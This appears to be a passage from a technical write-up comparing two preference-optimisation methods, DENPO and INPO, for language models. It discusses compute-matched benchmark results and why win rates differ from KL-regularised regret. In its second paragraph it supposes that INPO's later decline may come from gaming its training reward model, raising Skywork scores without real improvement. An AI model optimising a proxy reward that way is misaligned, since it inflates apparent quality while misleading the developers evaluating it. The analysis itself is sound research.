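DENPO trains two policies per iteration, so each iteration takes 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 7.2 for INPO. To test whether the extra computation explained the gain, Nan and colleagues continued INPO to six iterations (45.9 GPU-hours in total) and compared it with DENPO after three (47.9 GPU-hours). On AlpacaEval with the smaller judge, INPO scored 45.6% and DENPO 57.9%.

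INPO's best checkpoint, from earlier in the same run, reached 54.0%, so most of the final gap comes from INPO getting worse with further training. DENPO still beat this checkpoint on three of the four benchmarks and tied on MT-Bench, but the comparison covers only one training run per method.

The decline is hard to interpret as regret, because in the theory regret per round tends to fall as more comparisons make the fitted preferences more accurate. INPO may have become unstable, or it may have learned to raise its score from the Skywork model in ways that did not raise its score from the benchmark judge. The benchmark score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

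### What win rates can and cannot measure

A win rate measures the quality of a policy's responses according to a particular judge. It is closer to the reward part of ordinary regret than to KL-regularised regret, because it includes no penalty for leaving the reference policy. Including that penalty can change the result. If the benchmark win rate stood in for the one in the training objective, an extra KL divergence of about 19 would cancel a 4.6-point gain in win rate at the default weight of 1/400. Log-probabilities add up over every token of a response, so a difference this large is quite possible for long answers.

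The best settings of INPO and DENPO also use different penalties, with η at 400 for INPO and 1,600 for DENPO. Each value of η defines a different ideal policy, so ranking the two methods by KL-regularised regret would require choosing one η and applying it to both.

Win rates do not measure temperature-zero regret either, even if the developer sets the model's sampling temperature to zero. That setting selects the most likely next token at each step. Temperature-zero regret concerns the response with the highest fitted reward, which the model may be very unlikely to produce if the reference policy rarely gives it. Best-of-n sampling comes closer to selecting that response as n grows.

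The growth rate of regret is even harder to estimate, because three training iterations give only three points on a curve. A headline comparison of final models also ignores losses along the way. For example, DENPO with the eightfold step was behind INPO on both AlpacaEval measures after the first iteration and ahead after the second and third. Cumulative regret would include that early loss.

Experiments of this kind could nevertheless measure the difference in KL-regularised regret between two methods. When a reward model supplies the training labels, the experimenter can treat its scores as the true reward. The average score of a policy's responses estimates its expected reward, and the average of log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] over the same responses estimates its KL divergence. These two estimates give an estimate of J(π) for any chosen η. The value of the soft optimum is unknown because it involves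 a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both methods and cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. Repeating this for every policy deployed during training would show which method had the lower cumulative regret, and by how much.
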